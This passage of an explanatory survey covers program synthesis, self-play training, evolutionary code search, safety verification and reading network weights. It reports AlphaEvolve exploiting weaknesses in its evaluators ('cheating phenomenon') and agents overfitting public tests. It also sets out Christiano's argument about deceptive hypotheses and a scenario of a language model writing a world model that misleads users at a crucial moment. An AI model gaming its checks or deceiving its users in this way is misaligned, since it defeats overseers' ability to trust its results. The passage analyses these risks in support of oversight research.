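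But the version with an empty library could solve the tasks too. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that carrying routines forward made the agent more efficient without increasing the number of tasks it solved. Abstract actions were not always responsible for the savings, either. On three levels of another game, MiniHack, neither TheoryCoder-2 nor WorldCoder used any new tokens, although WorldCoder has no abstract actions and only kept its world model.

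Building a library also takes extra tokens at first. On seven of the 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used more tokens than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that chose the moves directly. Over all 13, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, compared with 157,000 for o4-mini. The library saved tokens overall because later levels needed the same skills.

### Why the library stops growing

The researchers ordered the BabyAI levels so that the first two each taught a skill and the final levels required both. The results show that TheoryCoder-2 can combine routines after suitable lessons, but they don't show whether it can work out which lessons it needs by itself.

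DreamCoder picks tasks at random and learns from those it can solve, so the tasks don't need to be in order of difficulty. But it still needs a collection in which some tasks are easy enough to start with and others share useful structure. In the 2018 paper, Ellis and colleagues asked whether assembling such a collection is any easier than designing a language by hand. They expected people to keep designing some languages themselves, at least in the near term.

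The starting primitives also matter. In most of its experiments, DreamCoder began with useful routines such as map. In one test, it started with only recursion and a few operations from 1959 Lisp, an early programming language. It rediscovered the missing routines and solved all 20 introductory programming exercises, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that starting from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI.

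It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the choice of tasks and primitives, because the main comparisons remove parts of the learning system but leave its training tasks the same. A useful test would be to train the same system on several independently chosen collections of tasks and see how much its score on new problems changes.

With a fixed set of solved tasks, the library must eventually stop growing, because each new routine has to shorten the collection, counting the routine's own definition. The three programs in the earlier table contain 25 symbols, so even if every routine shortened the collection by only one symbol, the system could add fewer than 25. Further growth would require solutions to new tasks. DreamCoder's imaginary tasks don't provide them, because it uses those tasks to train the network and builds the library only from real ones. Ellis and colleagues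 say that an important next step is to build systems that set their own problems.

The search can also stall before the library has captured all the useful patterns. Without its network, EC2 improved quickly at first and then stopped solving new tasks. Each added routine broadened the search, and the system had no good way to choose which routines to try.

Some systems therefore remove routines as well as adding them. DreamCoder discards routines useful for only one task. LILO rebuilds its library from the original primitives in every cycle, so it can drop a poor choice from an earlier cycle.

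### Shorter programs or new capacity?

Every routine that EC2, DreamCoder and LILO add is shorthand for code the system could already write. If we replace each name with its definition, DreamCoder's five-call sorting program becomes the 32-call version. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent programs "could in principle be written in the starting language". If that language can't express "powers of two except 32", no routine built from its primitives can.

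In practice, though, a program that takes 10^72 years to find is useless. The rise from 3.7% to 79.6% on the text-editing problems is a real improvement in what DreamCoder can do within ten minutes. The evidence shows that library learning can help a search find many more programs in a practical amount of time, but not that it expands the set of programs a language can express.

Shorter programs can also change the system's answers, even if it has unlimited time to search. Suppose that "keep the last word" takes eight symbols in the starting language and "keep the last six characters" takes four. After two examples with the outputs "Turing" and "Hopper", the system would favour the shorter rule and turn "John von Neumann" into "eumann". If earlier tasks had led it to store "keep the last word" as a single routine, it would favour "Neumann" after the same two examples. Practice on unsuitable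 tasks could also push it towards the wrong rule.

A system with a restricted language can express more if someone adds a new primitive or lets it write in a more general language. TheoryCoder-2 writes its world models in Python, which can express any rule a computer can follow, so its practical limit is which rules its language model can propose. GPT-4o could write the abstract actions "pick up" and "unlock" after seeing only a game's starting position, probably because both are common in its training text. Ahmed and colleagues expect that in less familiar environments, the agent will also have to learn abstract actions by trial and error, which TheoryCoder-2 can't yet do.

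## How far can a system go on data it makes itself?

Several systems now set their own problems, as DreamCoder's designers had hoped. The most extreme starts with two untrained networks and no data, yet it gets better at predicting text, music and pictures it has never trained on. This kind of practice can teach general skills, like noticing that a sequence repeats, but it can't supply facts about the world. Most systems that do useful work also need a signal from outside, such as a compiler's error messages, and if that signal is misleading, they learn the wrong things.

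These systems all write programs, but none of them is an example of Bayesian program synthesis, because none calculates a posterior.

### Two untrained networks

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two small networks at the same time. The *generator* writes programs, and the *learner* is trained to predict what the programs print. Both networks start with random weights.

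The programs are in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language with eight instructions. A program moves along a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. It can raise or lower the number in a cell, repeat a group of instructions, read in a random number, or print a number. For example, the program `+[.++]` prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first plus sign raises a cell from 0 to 1. The brackets then repeat the instructions inside them, which print the number and add 2, until the cell holds 0. Because the number wraps round from 255 to 1, the cell never holds 0, and the program keeps going until the machine stops it.

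With enough time and memory, this language can express any rule that a computer can follow. Every string of instructions also runs without an error, which matters because an untrained generator writes gibberish.

Each round of training goes like this:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some old programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. The machine runs all of them and records what they print.
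3. The learner adjusts its weights to predict each printed number from the ones before it.
4. The generator adjusts its weights to write more programs like those that earned a high reward.

### Why rewarding difficulty fails

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner predicted badly. But the easiest way to make a sequence hard to predict is to put random numbers in it, so the generator would fill the training data with noise that the learner could never get better at predicting.

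Their reward instead compares how a program's output would push the learner's weights next with how those weights have moved since the halfway point of the training so far. The reward is high if the push is strong and in a similar direction to the earlier movement. The idea is that the effects of reusable patterns add up over many rounds, while the effects of noise mostly cancel out.

Suppose the learner had only two weights, and they had recently moved by (3, 1). The numbers here are invented.

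| Program's output | Push on the weights | Match with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Endless zeros, which the learner already predicts | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random numbers | (1, −3) | 0 |
| A new sequence that extends a familiar pattern | (2, 1) | 7 |

The match is the sum of the products, so the last row is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The real calculation also scales each weight by the size of its usual training steps and drops the sign of the result.

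The researchers tested several versions of the reward using learners with a million parameters. The table gives the average number of bits each learner needed to encode a byte of real data, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would take 8 bits per byte.

| Version | Web text | C code | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
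| Rewards shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Reward for the drop in error after one update | 7.40 | 6.37 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.09 | 7.83 |

Measuring learning progress by the drop in error after one update, the most obvious method, worked much worse than comparing directions. The row with shuffled rewards is harder to explain, because those rewards carried no information about which programs had helped, yet this version achieved about 74% of the full system's improvement over random programs on text and 83% on C code. Cowsik and colleagues cite the test as evidence that the reward matters. It clearly does for images, where shuffling lost most of the improvement, but most of the gain on text and code must have another cause, perhaps that the generator keeps retraining on its own earlier programs.

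### What carries over to real data

The main question was whether more computation spent on practice would improve the learner's predictions of real data. The researchers converted web text, small photographs, speech, melodies, human DNA, computer code and formal proofs into bytes. The learner predicted each byte from those before it, up to about 4,000 of them, without adjusting its weights. Its error followed a power law:

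error = *E* + *A* / *C*^*b*

*C* is the amount of computation, *E* is the error that more computation can't remove, and *b* determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. For web text, *b* was 0.123, so ten times the computation multiplies the removable error by 10^−0.123, or about 0.75.

| Data | *b*, self-play | *b*, training on real data | Removable error cut by 10 times the computation (self-play) |
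|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 | 25% |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 28% |
| Melodies | 0.249 | – | 44% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 63% |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |

Self-play often has a higher exponent than training on real data, which means its error approaches its floor faster. But that floor should be higher for a learner that has never trained on a real sentence, so a higher exponent doesn't make self-play better. At 5.34 bits per byte, the million-parameter learner was about as uncertain of the next character as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones.

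The DNA result is less impressive than its exponent suggests. The DNA file contains only eight distinct symbols, so a learner that knew only this would need 3 bits per symbol. Learners trained on random programs already reached 3.02 bits, and self-play reached 2.29. The image exponent is also unreliable. It fell from 0.145 to 0.066 when the researchers stored the same photographs with the colour values in a different order, although they report that the order had no appreciable effect on how well the learner predicted.

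An adaptive generator did make a large difference. When the system drew programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones, as Solomonoff's does, the error fell much more slowly. Useful programs are very rare under that prior. None of 164 million random draws printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. In the self-play runs, examples of all four had appeared by round 512, after roughly half a million new programs.

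Training data designed by a person could still beat self-play in the domains it suited. The team trained other learners on sentences from random grammars, which have the kind of nested structure found in language. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

Self-play also taught the learner to pick up rules from a few examples in its input. In one test, it saw pairs of numbers followed by their sums, which wrapped round at 256. At first it copied numbers it had just seen. After about four examples it added the lower four binary digits correctly, and after about eight it added the upper four correctly too. The learners trained on random programs or on grammars failed most of the six tasks of this kind. This fits the earlier account of in-context learning, in which practice rounds act as a prior, except that here a network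 generated them.

Self-play also helped prepare networks for ordinary training. A network that began with self-play needed 35% fewer bytes of real sound recordings to finish training than one that began with random weights, and 28% fewer bytes of images. These figures leave out the computation spent on self-play, and the gap in accuracy had become much smaller by the end of training.

No real data changed the weights, but "zero data" needs some qualification because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the error on web text and DNA. The results for those two therefore aren't fully independent. The researchers also chose the reward after trying several others, and added ten shortcuts to the language, such as one that empties a cell. The random programs in their comparison could use the same shortcuts. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which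 is tiny by current standards. In a Ynet report, Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, calls it a proof of concept in small models. It is not yet known whether it works in very large ones.

### Why practice can't supply facts

Suppose two worlds differ only in whether airlines are busiest in July or January. A self-play run would be the same in both, because it uses no data from either, so the learner would end up with the same weights. It could learn to recognise a peak that repeats every twelve steps and apply this to a year or two of monthly passenger numbers, but it couldn't know which month would be busiest before seeing them.

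Cowsik and colleagues call the general skill *universal structure* and the particular fact *contingent information*. They suggest treating the two as separate resources:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*c^β + *C* / *D*u^γ

Here *N* is the size of the network, *D*c is the amount of contingent information it has learned from, *D*u is the amount of universal structure, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. A bigger network shrinks the term with *N*. Self-play can shrink only the last term, so the term with *D*c stays the same however long the system practises. This is an interpretation of the results rather than a finding, since the experiments don't measure the two resources separately.

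The limit still leaves a lot of room for self-teaching, because simple rules can have consequences that take enormous work to discover. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the short rules of Go and learned to play extremely well through games against itself. A system that has the right rules can teach itself a lot about their consequences, but it can't tell from practice alone whether those rules match the real world.

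### Problems that Python can mark

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also use self-made tasks, but they start with language models that have already trained on a huge amount of text. "Zero" refers only to what comes afterwards. One model both sets coding problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with something missing:

- The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
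- It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that works.
- It sees a description and some inputs with their outputs, and writes the program. The answer must also work on examples that it hasn't seen.

The system runs the programs in Python to get the right answers. The model earns a reward of 1 for solving a problem. For setting one, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125, and one that it always gets right earns nothing. A problem that the solver never gets right also earns nothing, so the model can't score well just by making its problems harder.

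The system guards against randomness more crudely, by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This check also excludes useful probabilistic programs, and a program that printed the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 13 for one with 14 billion. Training on human problems sometimes worked better. Three models trained that way scored higher in mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.5 points from curated problems but 3.2 from its own.

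Python marks the model's answers accurately. If the model marked them itself, training would reinforce many of its mistakes. But Python only calculates what a program does, so it adds no facts about the world.

### Searching for a higher score

Some systems search for one good program without changing the language model's weights. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a person supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, code that runs any candidate program and scores it. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and suggest changes. The evaluator scores the changed programs, and a database stores them for use in later prompts.

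In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several, usually by writing programs that search for an answer rather than state one. Calling a language model is slow, but a single call can produce a search program that tries millions of possibilities in a couple of minutes.

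Human expertise made a large difference. In a problem about arranging points and lines, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it. They concluded that the system is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new insight.

People also design AlphaEvolve's search procedure, and the language model only proposes programs within it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) hands the search to a coding agent but still uses an outside verifier to score the results. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve does not train its language model on the problem it is solving. A run therefore produces some better programs but leaves the model unchanged.

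### GPT-5 and an obscure language

Idris is a programming language with about 2,300 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. Its compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, is very strict about what it accepts. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested several ways of helping GPT-5 with 56 Idris exercises.

| Help | Exercises solved |
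|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| One round of failed tests | 27 (48%) |
| Five rounds of failed tests | 27 (48%) |
| A guide to its own common errors | 30 (54%) |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 (61%) |
| Up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests | 54 (96%) |

Li said in ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* that she had expected an improvement of about 10%. Many of the errors were small, such as using a name that Idris didn't recognise. The compiler could identify the exact mistake, whereas the manual gave only general advice. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, similarly finds that compiler feedback helps more than an example in the prompt, especially when a model makes many simple errors.

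It is less clear that GPT-5 "learned" Idris, because its weights never changed and the corrections helped it only with the exercise it was working on. Only the last method allowed 20 rounds, and Li and Krishnamachari didn't test 20 attempts without error messages, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from retrying. Retrying alone probably wasn't enough, since five rounds of failed tests did no better than one. Li and Krishnamachari also warn that GPT-5 may have seen solutions to these exercises in training. Still, it is useful that people who didn't know Idris got working programs.

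### What each system keeps

| System | What it looks for | Outside check | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with zero data | Programs that are good practice | None | Both networks' weights and a store of programs |
| Absolute Zero | Coding problems and their solutions | Python | New weights and a store of problems |
| AlphaEvolve | A program with a high score | An evaluator that people supply | The best programs |
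| GPT-5 with the Idris compiler | A program that passes the tests | The compiler and the tests | The finished program |

Self-play with zero data comes closest to Bayesian program synthesis. Its generator starts near a prior over programs, and training penalises it for moving away. Taken by itself, this part of the training would lead the generator to write each program with a probability proportional to:

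prior × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This looks like Bayes' rule, but the second factor measures how useful a program is as practice, not how probable it makes the data. The other three systems select programs for passing a test, achieving a high score or making good problems, and none of them keeps track of how plausible the alternatives are.

### What slows self-improvement down

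Evolutionary coding agents waste much of their search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In a typical mathematics run, only six steps led from the starting program to the best one, and most of the other rounds led to dead ends. The most common edit was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

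Waste matters less when each test is quick. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published result on one easy problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. Designing a good evaluator can take more effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The choice of score made a difference in one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, which involved arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, and a score based on the distances between them worked better and faster.

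The search will also exploit any weakness in the evaluator. Suppose a curve must never fall below zero, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points. A program can then score well with a curve that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps like this and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

Bad programs can pass even a fair test by luck, as we saw with the Occam bound. If a run produces 10,000 programs that are each wrong on 5% of inputs, around 59 of them will pass 100 random tests. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem when they rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. *CVEvolve* (2026) therefore recommends keeping some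 test data out of the search.

In many fields, the evaluator would have to be a real experiment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear tests with little noise. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions from its language models. If each took a week to test in the laboratory, testing 1,000 one at a time would take about 19 years. A simulation would be faster, but the system would then learn about the simulation, including its mistakes.

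### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research suits these methods unusually well because computers can run many of its experiments. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, and that in two days it improved a method of managing computer memory, work that had previously taken people months.

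These savings are valuable, and they feed back into the technology that produced them, but they fall well short of rapid self-improvement. Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%, and each new saving is usually harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. Its September system card reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

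The two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 55% as long, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

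Whether progress sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, the gains approach a total of 50%. If each improvement leads to a slightly larger one, the total keeps growing without limit. We can't tell which of these is happening from the share of research that Claude leads or the share of code it writes.

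## Can people check the models such a system writes?

People can check a short program in ways that a network's weights don't readily allow. They can read it, run it on any input, compare it with the previous version, and sometimes prove that it will never do a particular thing. These checks can show what the program does, but it is much harder to show that the program matches the world, because a wrong program can fit every observation so far.

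### What a checker can do with a program

Suppose a company wants to be sure that its spreadsheet tool never invents a surname. The rule "keep the last word" splits a name at the spaces and returns the last piece. Every piece comes from the original name, so the output does too, whatever name someone types. That short argument is a proof. If a network did the same job and got a million test names right, the company could only conclude that it probably makes fewer than about three mistakes per million on similar names. (Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, but this gets much harder as the networks grow.)

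Comparing versions is useful when a system keeps rewriting its own model. Zeng and colleagues found that when Schema repaired its program for the mirror game without certification, the program's agreement with the recorded history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Anyone who replayed the history would have noticed the drop, and a line-by-line comparison would have shown which code to look at. Comparing versions of a neural network explains very little, because further training can shift most of its weights slightly.

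People can also use a computer to do some of the reading. Saad and colleagues wrote a few lines of code to count the airline programs with a periodic part or a change point. For tables of data, they used a different DSL and checked whether one column helps to predict another. The programs revealed relationships that standard correlation measures miss. A correlation can be close to zero, for example, when one quantity falls and then rises as the other increases.

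The paper prints one of the 60 airline programs. Without its numbers, it looks like this:

(noise + constant) × (periodic + linear + linear) + noise

Saad and colleagues describe the model as a sum of linear and periodic components along with white noise. That is roughly right, but seeing why takes some work. The constant only changes the scale, and two straight lines add up to another straight line. The first "noise" is trickier because the second bracket multiplies it. The size of the random variation therefore changes over the years, which the short description leaves out. Anyone deciding how far to trust a forecast for a particular month would need to know this.

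Counting symbols can mislead too. The code looks for a periodic symbol anywhere in the program, so a cycle too faint to notice counts as much as a large summer peak.

### Do people understand what they read?

Experiments with learned rules have had mixed results. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues showed people logic programs that a computer had learned from examples of a relation. The participants couldn't work out the relation from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the program.

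In a later study, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game. Compared with people who learned on their own, those given rules learned by a machine did better when the rules were simple enough to follow and worse when they were too hard.

Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York flats. The model's formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants could see it. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing a formula made people worse at noticing when the model had made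 a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These were simple formulas, and a program with loops and exceptions is harder to follow. The result is a serious problem for the optimistic case, which assumes that people can correct a model better when they can see how it works.

### Length, names and perception

Even a careful reader will struggle with a long program. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer understands each line correctly 99.9% of the time. The reviewer would understand every line of a 10-line program 99% of the time, but every line of a 1,000-line program only 37% of the time.

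Library learning shortens programs but moves some of the difficulty into the library's routines. DreamCoder's sorting program makes five calls instead of 32, but to follow it, a reader has to know what each routine does, and some of the routines call others. Muggleton and colleagues found that invented routines without meaningful names made programs harder to understand, even apart from the program's complexity.

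LILO deals with this by asking a language model to name the routines, but the system doesn't check that the names are accurate. Suppose a routine called "remove_duplicates" removes only adjacent repeats. It works on sorted lists but turns 3, 3, 5, 3 into 3, 5, 3. A reviewer who trusted the name would miss the mistake, but might have checked a routine called "fn_42" more carefully.

Many programs also rely on a neural network to recognise people and objects. For example, a program might stop a robot whenever a network reports a person within two metres. Someone could prove that the robot always stops after such a report. But if the network misses one person in 1,000, the robot will fail to stop for that person, even though the program works as intended.

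Schema avoids this problem in its games, because its language model writes readable code that turns coloured cells into objects. That works on a grid where every cell has an exact colour. Nobody knows how to write a short, readable program that reliably finds people in photographs, so designers use neural networks for that.

### Two programs that agree on everything so far

Suppose a system learns to identify leap years from a calendar that covers 1901 to 2026. Here are two programs it might find.

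| Year | Divisible by 4 | Divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | ordinary | ordinary |
| 2000 | leap | leap |
| 2024 | leap | leap |
| 2100 | leap | ordinary |

The programs agree on all 126 years in the calendar, so both have a likelihood of 1. If the simpler program is ten bits shorter, it starts out about a thousand times as plausible, and the data don't change that. The programs will also agree on every year through 2099, so more data wouldn't help until 2100, when the simpler program will be wrong.

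The Occam bound applies only to new inputs from the same source as the examples. Here that means years picked at random between 1901 and 2026, so the bound doesn't cover 2100.

Reading the code can help if the reader already knows the century rule and notices that it is missing. A computer can help if the system has kept both programs, since it can search for the first year on which they differ, and a person can then judge which answer is right. With only one program, a checker who doesn't know the rule has no reason to try 2100. This is a practical reason to keep several programs, even when one is far more probable than the rest.

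Schema's certification has the same limit, because it only requires a program to reproduce the recorded history. In the game with the refuelling stations, a program that treated them as reusable would have fitted the record until the player returned to one. Schema could learn from that mistake and try again, which may not be possible in a chemical plant or a hospital.

### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

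The leap-year program is wrong by accident. We could also add a line to the correct program that makes it give the opposite answer from 2027 onwards. The result would fit the same 126 years, although the extra line would make it longer and lower its prior. Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* argues that deceptive hypotheses may not always have this disadvantage. The argument concerns Solomonoff's prior, and it goes like this:

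1. The prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Given enough time, intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes.
3. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions, and that part of their own universe's output serves as a prediction.
4. They could make that output match the data those people have already seen, so that the program simulating them keeps its weight.
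5. At a crucial moment, they could change the prediction to influence a decision.

An honest explanation of the data doesn't need the beings, but it has to describe our universe and then specify where in it the data come from, such as one particular camera, and that could take many bits. The beings can concentrate on the places where predictions matter most, so Christiano argues that their program might need fewer bits. If it were five bits shorter, it would start with 32 times the weight and keep that advantage as long as both programs predicted correctly.

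One reply is that Solomonoff's guarantee limits the learner's total error. The learner would give the beings less weight each time they misled it, so they couldn't do so indefinitely. That is some reassurance to someone forecasting sales, but much less to someone making a single irreversible decision.

It is also doubtful that the beings could know enough about us to find the right moment, or that they would care. These objections are hard to settle because they depend on what unknown beings in simulated universes would want and could do.

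For practical systems, the amount of computation matters more. A learner with a time limit could never simulate a universe for long enough to produce intelligent life. Suppose its prior also subtracts one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. A simulation of 10^50 steps would then lose about 166 bits. An exact simulation of our universe would incur the same kind of penalty, so the learner would favour rough, quick models of what it observes.

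AutoGP avoids this problem for a simpler reason, which is that it can only combine five basic patterns, such as trends and cycles, and no practical combination of them contains an agent that makes plans. Systems that write Python could express such a program in principle, but they would never find it, and it would take too long to run.

A more realistic danger comes from whatever proposes the programs. A language model with aims of its own could write a world model that fitted the whole history but misled its users at an important moment, and it wouldn't have to simulate a universe to do so. Bayes' rule would offer little protection, because it compares programs only on the data seen so far. None of the systems described earlier has shown any sign of doing this. AlphaEvolve's programs did exploit gaps in their evaluators, but without any long-term plan.

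### Proving that an action is safe

Since fitting the past isn't enough, some researchers want AI systems to prove in advance that their actions are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A *world model* predicts how the system's actions will affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
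- A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and provides a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Tenenbaum co-authored the paper, which is closely connected to program synthesis. If a world model is written as a probabilistic program, a verifier can analyse it and an expert can read it.

Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a 1,000-litre tank. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, water flows in at no more than 3 litres a second, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. If the valve starts to close at 900 litres, at most 60 more litres can enter, for a total of 960. The verifier can therefore prove that the tank won't overflow.

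Suppose a storm sends in 6 litres a second. The tank would need to hold 1,020 litres, so it overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on a world model that was wrong.

Critics argue that this would happen constantly outside simple systems. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) stresses that a proof applies to symbols in a model, not directly to the physical world. For many of the threats people worry about most, Dickson doubts anyone will soon have a good enough model. To prove that a new strand of DNA is harmless, for instance, we would need to predict what it does inside a human body.

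Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. The tank's designers could allow for up to 10 litres a second and start closing the valve at 800 litres. This would cover the storm but leave a fifth of the tank empty. In more complicated settings, a cautious model might allow for so many possibilities that the verifier would approve almost nothing useful.

A system that keeps several hypotheses can also be cautious in another way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes judging an action by the most dangerous hypothesis that is still plausible. Suppose the system gives 98% probability to the 3-litre model and 2% to the 6-litre one, with the valve still set at 900 litres. The average risk of an overflow is 2%, so a rule that allows 5% would accept the setting. If the system checks the 6-litre model separately,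 it finds that the tank would certainly overflow under that model, so it rejects the setting. This is a good use of a posterior, but it doesn't help if no hypothesis includes a storm.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It is unclear how much of the full proposal anyone has shown to work outside narrow engineering problems. Systems that write world models have progressed fastest in small games, and even there the models have gaps. Twin's finished programs, for example, were much less accurate on untried moves than on recorded ones. Its designers also found goals harder to learn than rules. This matters for the safety specification, because people would have to define harm in situations far messier than a game.

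### Are networks becoming easier to inspect?

The case for programs depends partly on networks being unreadable, but researchers can already trace some of a network's calculations or identify patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas. Some have trained language models to inspect networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Weight Oracles, which read a network's weights with some help from ordinary code. They simulated small language models with up to 99% accuracy on new cases.

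The most widely discussed results come from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT paper by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026). It reports that GPT-6 Astra can read and change networks without being trained to do so. In one test, the model received the 17,253 weights of a network that plays Breakout and named the game with 99% confidence, though it had no tools and couldn't run the network. According to Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, the model identified all four games in the experiment and all three shapes in a similar one.

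The games were easier to recognise than this suggests. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labelled the inputs with terms such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python turn the weights into a heat map, on which a person can see the player moving along the bottom of the screen in Breakout. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do the task. If the job doesn't need a frontier model, that is good news for people who want to check networks.

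Astra also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it hit its length limit. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and that Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The same approach raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which seldom got stuck in loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The repair therefore probably helped Qwen by reducing repetition, not by teaching it new mathematics.

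Astra had more than the numbers to help it find this repair. It could write Python and run Qwen on practice questions, and the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's internal signals in a chosen direction. The repair is still useful evidence that an AI system with ordinary research tools can find and fix a specific fault, but it doesn't show that the system understands the rest of the network.

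Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, separates the experiments that measured thousands of trials from those that rest on three or four correct answers, and credits the MIT team with releasing complete logs. One of the failures may be the most informative result for checking AI systems, because it involved sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, which is much closer than Breakout to what a safety inspector would want to find. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models was sycophantic. According to Ahmed, Astra couldn't identify it from the weights alone, but could when it had access to the models' attention patterns.

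Ahmed tested whether this kind of reading might depend partly on recognising famous datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools or class names. One group of networks used CIFAR-10, a popular collection of photographs of vehicles and animals. Ahmed then reordered one network's outputs and, separately, shuffled its weights.

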